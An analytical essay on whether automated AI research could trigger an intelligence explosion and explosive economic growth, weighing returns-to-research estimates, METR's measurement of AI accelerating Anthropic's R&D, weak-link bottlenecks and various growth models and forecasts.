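The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. Very few quantities grow at an accelerating rate for long, so he thinks the claim needs strong evidence, but he finds mostly suggestive stories. He gives several reasons to expect improvement to slow: ideas get harder to find, some stages of research hold up others, and physical limits set in. Enormous growth in computing power has also brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess.

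Automated research might sustain faster growth even if new ideas keep getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the growth in the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, or about four doublings of research effort. Over the same period, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. An AI whose research ability grew in proportion to transistor counts would have easily kept ahead of the rising difficulty.

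Few people would say that computers became two million times as useful, though, so Thorstad's objection has more force here. The equation assumes that doubling A doubles research effort. If A measures something that matters less and less for research, the loop could weaken even as A kept rising.

Chess does not show whether that is happening, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure progress. Players' strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating, which Ord notes is the logarithm of a more basic measure. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds. Neither scale measures how much each gain helps with the next, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

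Hanson's rule about imaginable feedback loops is a good reason to start with a low estimate for AI that improves AI, but evidence about this loop should be able to change that estimate. By late 2026 there was more evidence about the exponents, and about how much AI was speeding up its own development, than when Hanson or Thorstad first objected.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, often called the returns to research effort, rather than each exponent separately. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the conventional method, which compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If software efficiency doubled every three years while the number of researchers doubled every four, the ratio would be 4/3. A ratio above 1 means progress would accelerate once AI did all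 the research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio of software improvement to growth in research effort in three areas of AI research. Their central estimates were 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the areas their 90 percent intervals included values well below 1. The widest interval ran from 0.38 to 2.7.

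Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's exponents, which gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and assume that efficiency initially doubles every four and a half months. Each doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the last. After about 17 months, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it is today.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because doubling the number of researchers would then more than double their progress. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the speed of the acceleration depends on the gap between the exponents. With the same ratio, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about three years if it were 0.6. An explosion would remain possible in all these cases, but governments and companies would have twice as long to react with a λ of 0.6.

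Computing power is a more serious problem, because researchers need it to test their ideas. The number of researchers and the supply of computing grew together in the past, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates may have come from more computing. If computing supplied half of the growth in effective research input, the average ratio of about 1.4 should be 0.7. A loop that ran on a fixed number of computers would then slow down. Some improvements also work well only at a large scale. The transformer, the design behind most language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs.

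Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that if they must, a software explosion on fixed computing power is impossible. It might be possible if AI researchers could learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

Some omissions could instead lead the estimates to understate the effect of automated research. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, and they count researchers without adjusting for ability. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. If so, more capable AI would add more to research than the equation predicts.

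AI could also add millions of researchers at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. An AI model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Economists have tested their equations on research workforces that grew by a few percent a year. Such a sudden increase might achieve much less than the equations imply, because some problems have to be solved one after another.

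In July, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a note on a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists. They are least certain about how much progress in AI models speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Acceleration could fade for lack of data, computing power or experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

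### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI systems wrote a few percent of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes.

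For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index of many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

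Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Other choices in the analysis give a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The result is still the strongest sign so far that the loop has begun to work, because it concerns the speed of progress and comes from people who had access to information inside the company.

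A doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this increase from METR's result. Overall progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better algorithms, so if better algorithms alone caused the speed-up, they must have been arriving roughly two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for experiments, and if labour and computing matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

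Cotra sees this as a reason to expect very rapid further acceleration. But if, as in her arithmetic, ten times as much research labour only doubles the pace, AI has to add a great deal more labour for each further doubling. Computing in effect takes up half of the exponent λ, so the loop can accelerate on a fixed stock of computers only if β is below 0.5.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the boldest conclusion, though as recently as August it had written that its timelines had hardly changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI from METR's figures. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by then.

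All of them now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date is February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company, and the group published quickly and warned of possible errors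 in the modelling.

A year of faster progress also can't show whether the acceleration will last. A single large improvement in research tools could double the pace without causing any further increase. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising without faster growth in human staff or computing. Ord shows that even growth rates that rise over a limited period, such as 10 percent one month, 20 the next and then 30, are not enough to determine a process's long-run course.

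### From proofs to clinical trials

AI has had some of its most striking research successes in mathematics. By late 2026 it had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. These results are new, which shows that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. But mathematical results are also unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches, discard the failures and learn from the successes without waiting for a person to check its work.

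AI research has some of the same advantages, since an AI agent can change a program, run it and see whether the score improves. This is one reason to expect AI research to be automated early. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how well the findings apply to messier work. Ord thinks performance might level off on tasks where results can't be checked automatically, even with unlimited computing power.

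Most research that raises living standards eventually has to wait for physical processes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to accelerate most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

The trade group BIO found that drugs in development between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval. If finding a promising drug and testing it in the laboratory takes another five years, an AI that did this instantly would shorten the process from about 15 years to 10.5, because the trials would take as long as before.

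Choosing better drugs to test could help more. Only about 8 percent of the drugs that enter human trials are approved. If AI raised that to 50 percent, the same number of trials would produce about six times as many new medicines. Patients would benefit enormously, but companies couldn't repeat the gain, because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent. Richer societies could run more trials at once if they could find enough suitable patients.

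People could also shorten the trials. Pfizer and BioNTech started the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in July 2020 and had American authorisation by December. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that even then, the regulator's advisers did not hold a key meeting until almost a month after the companies announced the results. Paperwork and caution therefore take up some of the usual ten years, and biology takes up the rest, since nobody can learn in six months whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years. An AI model of the human body might eventually predict the answer, but researchers would first have to check its predictions against the results of long trials.

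Medicine has what Ord calls a generation time of about a decade when the next drug depends on what doctors learned from the last. Software developers might complete dozens of rounds of improvement in the ten years that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, while a drug company working at the usual pace would complete one.

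## Would the tasks machines do badly hold the economy back?

Clinical trials are a weak link, a necessary task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however good the other tasks become. Economists often illustrate the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. In 1993, Kremer named a theory of economic development after the seal.

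Small flaws can matter in the same way. If a job has 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets the whole job right only 36 percent of the time. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) imagines a system that writes well for weeks before it makes an error that could end its user's career. Somebody would have to check everything it writes, and the checking would become the weak link.

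### Why the cheap parts of the economy shrink

Weak links also shift spending towards things people still want but have not learned to produce more cheaply. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed this with string quartets. A quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with wages elsewhere or they will find other work. So concerts become more expensive compared with goods that factories make more efficiently every year. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

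Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, gives the example of corn. With modern machinery, a pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. If farmers gave the corn away, the chips would be at most 2.5 percent cheaper. The rest of the price pays for things like trucks, packaging and people who stock shelves.

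The same has happened with computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, according to Jones and Tonetti. Americans spend several times as much on restaurant meals as on computers.

Each sector's improvement adds to economic growth roughly in proportion to the sector's share of spending. Suppose half of the economy improves by 50 percent a year and the other half by 1 percent. Growth starts at about 25 percent, but if the products of the two halves are poor substitutes for each other, spending moves to the slow half and growth falls towards 1 percent.

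### What a partly automated economy could produce

Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks and the same number of workers on each. Machines then take over 90 of the tasks and can do as much of them as needed. If the workers all move to the other ten tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers, and output rises tenfold even if no task can replace any other.

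If tasks can partly replace one another, there is a further gain, because people can use more of what is free and less of what is scarce. Let f be the share of tasks that become free and s the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 when tasks are weak links. Moving the workers multiplies output by 1 / (1 − f), and substitution multiplies it again by (1 − f)^(−s / (1 − s)). Together they multiply output by

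(1 − f)^(−1 / (1 − s))

The table shows the result with and without workers moving. The growth rates are for the case where workers move, and they include only the gains from automation.

| Tasks that become free | Elasticity | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move | Growth if this takes 20 years | Growth if it takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No change | 2 times | 3.5% a year | 1.4% a year |
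| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0 | No change | 10 times | 12.2% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times | 25.9% | 9.6% |

The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. With an elasticity of 0.5, making half of all tasks free in ten years would raise output by 15 percent a year, while making nine tenths of them free over fifty years would raise it by less than 10 percent a year. Only one of the twelve growth rates in the table comes close to explosive growth, and it requires automating 90 percent of the economy's tasks in 20 years.

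Much also depends on whether workers can move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI did all cognitive work at no cost. They count this work as half of labour's income and a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, they find that output would rise by less than a fifth, assuming that no one moves to other work. If all the resources used for cognitive work could move to the remaining tasks without loss, output would rise by about 78 percent. For some years the actual gain would probably lie between these figures, because an accountant cannot become a nurse or an electrician overnight, and the new nurses and electricians would also need equipment.

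### Ordinary growth with almost everything automated

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, shows why growth need not be very fast even when machines do nearly everything. In the paper's model, one unit of labour does one unit of any task until somebody automates it, after which one unit of capital can do it instead. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Each year, machines take over the same fraction of the tasks that people still do.

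People do every task at first and almost none after a long time, yet output keeps growing at a steady rate and workers still earn about two thirds of all income. This happens because two forces balance. Machines take over more tasks, which raises the share of income that goes to their owners. But machines also become more plentiful, so what they produce gets cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. The few tasks left to people become very expensive, which keeps labour's share high.

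The growth rate in this model is roughly the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year, divided by (1 − s). Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks in US private business each year between 1950 and 2023. With an elasticity s of 0.3, that gives growth of about 2.4 percent a year, close to the long-run record. To grow by 30 percent a year, the economy would have to automate about 17 percent of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the 1950–2023 rate. After 20 years at that pace, people would do about 2.5 percent of the tasks they started with.

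So growth can jump tenfold only if the pace of automation also jumps roughly tenfold and stays there. Aghion and colleagues do not claim to know what the pace will be, and they write that economists know too little about the details that determine whether automation outpaces the falling price of machine-made goods. Their result shows that an economy can be almost fully automated and still grow slowly, but it gives no reason to think that AI will automate tasks at the historical rate.

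### Benjamin Jones's objection to Davidson

Benjamin Jones, whom Open Philanthropy asked to review Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, thought growth of 30 percent a year was implausible. He wrote that the world is already full of amazing technologies, but as they improve people are "left struggling with what those technologies don't do". Davidson conceded that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth, but thought there could be a period of explosive growth first. Both men's views appear in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*.

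The formula gives an idea of how long that period could be. If humans must always do a tenth of all tasks and the elasticity is 0.3, output can rise 27-fold before it levels off. At 30 percent growth a year, that takes about 12 and a half years. The period could last nearly 9 years with an elasticity of 0, and nearly 18 with 0.5. If humans had to do only one task in a hundred, all three periods would double.

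Davidson is therefore right that weak links are compatible with explosive growth for a while, since a 27-fold rise would exceed the 16-fold growth of the whole twentieth century. But Jones's objection is stronger against a lasting growth jump. Once machines had made their 90 percent of tasks nearly free, growth would depend on how fast people got better at the rest. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at a given task by only 0.5 percent a year, partly because a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays or doing algebra than one in 1950. On that assumption, the economy would be enormously rich but would grow more slowly than it does now.

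The two disagree less about what would happen if machines could do every task well. Benjamin Jones told Understanding AI that robots able to match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth". But in his 2026 article he thinks such complete automation is far off, because machines would have to excel at every kind of work and people would have to want robots to serve them in almost everything.

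### How well can one task replace another?

These results depend heavily on the elasticity, which economists have not measured directly. Most estimate instead how easily capital can replace labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review of such estimates by Gechert and colleagues, which supports an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these numbers as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms also let machines take over some tasks when wages rise. This makes labour look easier to replace than it would if workers kept the same tasks. They therefore use 0.3.

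The falling share of income that goes to computers also suggests an elasticity below 1. If computing could easily replace other things, people would have spent a larger share of their income on it as it got cheaper. On the other hand, labour's share of US business income is at its lowest since at least 1947. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, labour's share falls when machines take over new tasks faster than the tasks already automated get cheaper. Weak links have not kept workers' share of income from falling so far this century, though it could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to automation.

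These estimates may not apply well to an economy in which most tasks cost almost nothing, because they come from fairly small changes in wages and prices. With more time and larger price differences, people may find ways around a scarce task that aren't worth the trouble today, such as designing buildings that need no rewiring. That would raise the elasticity, but it could also fall once firms had made all the easy substitutions. With 90 percent of tasks free, an elasticity of 0.2 multiplies output by 18 and an elasticity of 0.6 by more than 300, so an error of this size matters more than almost anything else in the calculation.

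### Epoch AI's GATE model

In simulations with the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, Epoch AI found that economic growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI automates 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent required AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks, which is still far from full automation.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a society that invests in chips and in research that improves chips and software. The resulting increase in effective computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each one. Output rises, and part of it is reinvested in AI. Ben Golub's review praises the model's realism about technology. For example, better chip designs improve only future chips, while better software improves every chip already in use.

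GATE's default elasticity is about 0.6. At that value, the formula implies that making 30 percent of tasks free raises output about two and a half times. Growth is about 20 percent a year if this happens in five years, but less than 5 percent if it takes twenty. The 30 percent threshold is therefore low more because the model automates tasks quickly than because weak links do little harm. In the default simulation, growth reaches 23 percent in 2027. Epoch AI called this extremely unlikely when it published the results in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund now expects 3.4 percent.

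The model automates work so quickly partly because it assumes a single planner who knows how AI will develop and spends whatever would give people the most consumption in the long run. This planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Epoch AI points out that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so achieving full automation sooner could be worth a huge sum, but it could not fully explain why real investors spend so much less.

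GATE also leaves out several things that might slow automation. It ranks all tasks only by how much computing they need, without distinguishing mental from manual work. Critics note that it omits robots, the time firms take to learn to use the technology, and companies with enough market power to restrict supply. In the default version, people who lose their jobs move smoothly to other tasks.

Epoch AI tested some of these assumptions by changing the model so that investors were uncertain how much AI could automate, displaced workers could not move to other work, and AI companies kept only part of the benefits of their research. With all three changes, growth was 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, which is much slower than without them but still four times the world's present rate. Explosive growth arrived only around full automation.

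Other critics consider GATE too cautious. It does not allow an intelligence explosion in software alone, and it assumes that no technology outside AI improves. These omissions could partly offset the missing delays, but nobody knows by how much. The simulations make it hard to be confident that weak links would rule out explosive growth. They are much less useful for predicting when AI will have automated 30 percent of tasks, and most of the disagreement is about that timing.

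### Charles Jones's slow explosion

Charles Jones, who worked on the 2018 model, has since tried to estimate how quickly the weak links will disappear. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses computers to illustrate how much those links can limit productivity. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one person could use in the 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because she still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

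Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy with a strong feedback loop, in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. In one of their two scenarios, machines keep improving relative to people as they have in US business since 1950. Growth then rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration.

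In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must always stay human. If 3 percent of tasks stay human, growth eventually falls to the pace at which people improve. In the slower simulation, the outcomes with and without permanently human tasks look almost the same for about 75 years, because a few such tasks make little difference until machines have taken over most of the rest.

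Later versions of the model give faster growth. In the fastest case in Jones (2026), a talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates this to 2040. A 13 percent rate would be about four times the present rate, but less than half the rate that counts as explosive growth.

These forecasts depend on an AI research tool's estimates of how much work machines had taken over. Jones and Tonetti used the tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different decades. Their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people is very sensitive to these results. If the true rate of automation is half of what the tool reported, the minimum gap for US business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The data also end between 2017 and 2023, before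 AI agents could do much work on their own.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises a deeper problem with the model, which assumes that new ideas come from one general stock and help with every task in a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at the scarcest tasks, where they could make the most money. If nurses became the most expensive part of a hospital, inventors would have a strong reason to work on nursing. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that investment can increase. Human labour would then no longer be the main limit on growth, at least in tasks that software can do.

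These changes would probably bring the acceleration forward, but better incentives do not always produce a solution quickly. Companies had strong reasons to develop self-driving cars quickly, yet Charles Jones notes in his talk that people are still waiting for them to become common more than 20 years after some finished a desert race in 2005.

Bayesian Investor thinks nearly all the disagreement is about when robots will be able to do general human work. He expects this around 2030, rather than in the 2040s or later as in Charles Jones's model, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The elasticity between human and machine tasks would then hardly matter, because no essential task would need a person. Shortages of things like energy would limit growth instead. The logic is right, but the date is ambitious. Even if robots were that capable by 2030, factories might be making only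 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, so human labour would remain a weak link for some years after machines could in principle replace it.

### Which tasks might stay human?

Jones and Tonetti name several kinds of work that people will probably do for at least a few more decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal, playing professional sport and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These jobs are hard to automate for different reasons, some of which look more permanent than others.

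Electrical work is difficult for robots mainly because every old building is different. Few customers would care whether a person or a robot did the wiring. Physical work of this kind could delay a jump in growth until robots learn to do it and factories build enough of them, but it's unlikely to prevent one forever.

Care combines physical work with attention and trust. Benjamin Jones expects AI to make diagnosis much cheaper, but hospitals will still need people to give treatments and look after patients. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Charles Jones explains that radiologists do much more than read scans, so automating part of the job makes the rest more valuable. The example supports the idea of weak links, though it covers only ten years and software that did one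 part of the job.

Looking after small children may be the hardest job to automate. Understanding AI argues that no parent would leave a child with today's humanoid robots, and with good reason, because young children need love and affection to develop well. In a much richer society where machines did most other jobs, parents could meet part of this need by spending more time with their own children, but GDP would not count that unpaid care.

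Some customers prefer a person. Machines already make excellent coffee, but many people pay for a barista to operate one. People also watch human chess players, although a phone can beat the world champion. These examples show that the preference exists, but not how much people would pay to satisfy it. Cost disease would make it more expensive. If a cup of coffee now includes $2 for the barista's time and wages rise tenfold, that time will cost $20, while the machine's coffee may cost almost nothing. Richer customers could afford the difference, but many would probably buy from a barista less often.

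Such habits can change, as they did when most people got used to doing without elevator operators and travel agents. Performers are a special case because recording lets a few people serve a huge audience. A football match needs the same 22 players whether a thousand people or a billion watch it, so a taste for human athletes need not take up much of the world's labour.

Legal responsibility could keep people in other jobs. A court can punish a judge or doctor who behaves badly, but it can't punish software, and many laws require a qualified person to make or approve a decision. As with people who supervise AI agents, the effect on growth depends on how much of that person's time each decision takes. If a judge only signs rulings that software has written, the law protects her job but does little to slow growth. Companies can also accept legal liability, as the operators of driverless taxis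 do, and legislatures can change the rules when delay becomes expensive.

The effect of the remaining human tasks on growth depends on where in the economy they are. Baristas, nannies and athletes serve consumers directly and aren't needed to make steel or robots. If most permanently human work is like this, it would slow the growth of consumption, as in Trammell and Korinek's example, but not the growth of factories. But a shortage of electricians or of people to approve new factories would slow the production of the machines themselves.

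## What forecasts, economic models and data show so far

If weak links matter as much as many economists think, AI could improve very quickly without making the economy grow much faster. A large survey suggests that most experts expect roughly this.

### Rapid AI, modest growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions about the US economy made between October 2025 and February 2026 by 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run.

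The respondents also considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical work better than people, completes years of research in months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory. In all three, an ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

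Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent. The other groups answered similarly, giving the two scenarios a combined chance of 55 to 62 percent.

If the rapid scenario happens, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year, while the figure for experts as a whole is about 4 percent. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study for general readers, the US economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 with growth of 3.5 percent than with growth of 2.5 percent. The United States last averaged more than 3.5 percent a year over a ten-year period from 1992 to 2001.

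In the rapid scenario, machines could do most factory work as cheaply as people, which is most of what Hanson's argument requires. Given labour's share of income, ten times as much labour would multiply output by 3.4 to 4.6, even without more capital. Yet the median economist expects only a quarter more output twenty years after such machines become possible. Economists who give this answer were asked to assume such machines, so they must doubt that the machines would lead to much more output.

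Their written reasons are mostly familiar, such as slow adoption, slow construction, ageing populations and work that will still need people. Several economists also mentioned trade wars and the lack of precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make major scientific discoveries before 2030.

Slow construction could easily explain modest growth in 2030, but it doesn't adequately explain why economists expect a gain of only 25 percent by 2050. They must also expect something else to hold output back for decades, such as regulation or tasks that people will still have to do. Some may simply have started from growth of 2 or 3 percent and adjusted it up a little.

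Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Opinions also vary more within each group of experts than between groups, so surveying only economists would have found most of the same range of opinion.

The median forecasts are quite uncertain. For the rapid scenario, economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent. If the remaining 20 percent is split evenly between the two ends, they give about a one in ten chance of growth above 7 percent in that scenario. Multiplying this by the scenario's 14 percent probability gives a 1.4 percent chance that the scenario occurs and growth exceeds 7 percent. That figure leaves out cases where equally capable AI arrives after 2030, so it understates the chance of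 such growth by 2050.

### Estimates from 0.07 to 30 percentage points

Published estimates vary even more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, and the largest is more than 400 times the smallest.

The smallest estimate, 0.07 percentage points a year, comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumes that AI can help with 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy and that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of each task, and labour makes up a little over half of all costs, productivity rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade.

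Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh estimate growth of about 18 percent a year, assuming that AI can do every task within 20 years. The largest figure on the list, 30 percent, is from Epoch AI's GATE model, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect the US economy to average such growth over the next ten years. Both figures are total growth rates, so AI's contribution would be a few points lower.

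Acemoglu and Korinek are therefore describing very different technologies. Much of the spread in Cunningham's list comes from assumptions about what AI will be able to do, which Cunningham has argued are the main source of disagreement about AI's economic effects. Karger and colleagues reached a different conclusion after asking people about the same AI. Both findings can be right, because agreement on what AI can do would narrow the range of published estimates but still leave it wide.

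People who work in AI often expect much faster growth than most economists do. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying AI could raise growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. They also quote the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks 30 percent or more is possible this decade, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to allow for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read Douglas's phrase as growth of 100 percent a year, but two or three doublings over the decade would need only 15 to 23 percent a year.

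*AI 2040*, the sequel to the *AI 2027* scenario, is more extreme still. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from Faster, Please!, reports that real output in the scenario grows by 50 percent in 2032 and by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, and finds the economics absurd. Five years of doubling would make an economy 32 times as large.

### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues built their model at the Anthropic Institute to show how such assumptions lead to different growth rates. The model divides the economy into tasks and counts each time somebody performs one. For example, reviewing contracts is a task, and lawyers may use AI for some contracts but not others.

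How much AI raises output depends largely on three quantities: the share of tasks it can help with, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much more productive it makes the work. In the middle scenario, AI can help with 30 percent of tasks by 2030 and people use it 40 percent of the time, so it affects 12 percent of all work. It makes that work 57 percent more productive.

Productivity in the whole economy then rises by only about 3 percent, because most work does not involve AI. Higher returns also attract investment, which makes the capital stock 14 percent larger than it would otherwise be. Together, these changes make output 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. More than half of that gain comes from the additional capital.

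| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | None | 35% | 57% | About 120% |
| Output compared with no AI | Same | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Annual growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

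Growth of 5.4 percent would be faster than in any year of the dot-com boom, when growth peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999. Growth of 15.4 percent would be about half the rate that counts as explosive growth.

Even the extreme scenario is not a growth jump, because much of its growth comes from people adopting AI for the first time. In the model, AI affects only cognitive work, assumed to be 62 percent of all work. By 2030, AI is involved in nearly half of cognitive work. If adoption continued along the same curves, that share would reach about 90 percent by 2033, leaving little more to gain from wider use. Growth would then depend on further improvements in AI, or on robots that could do the other 38 percent of work.

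Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Research also plays a very small role in their model. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, partly because research still needs physical work. They describe this as probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the ways that research and automation can speed each other up. Korinek also co-authored the network model in which automated research leads to infinite growth within six years. The two models' results differ so much because the models include different things, so neither is good evidence by itself about how much automated research will contribute.

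Output in the extreme scenario also depends heavily on the supply of capital. It would be 21 percent higher than without AI if investors responded much less strongly to higher returns, and 43 percent higher if they supplied as much capital as firms wanted at the usual return.

The model cannot show which of its three scenarios is likely. Korinek and colleagues assign them no probabilities and write that nobody can yet rule any of them out. Anthropic reports in its guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, that some outside economists regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible.

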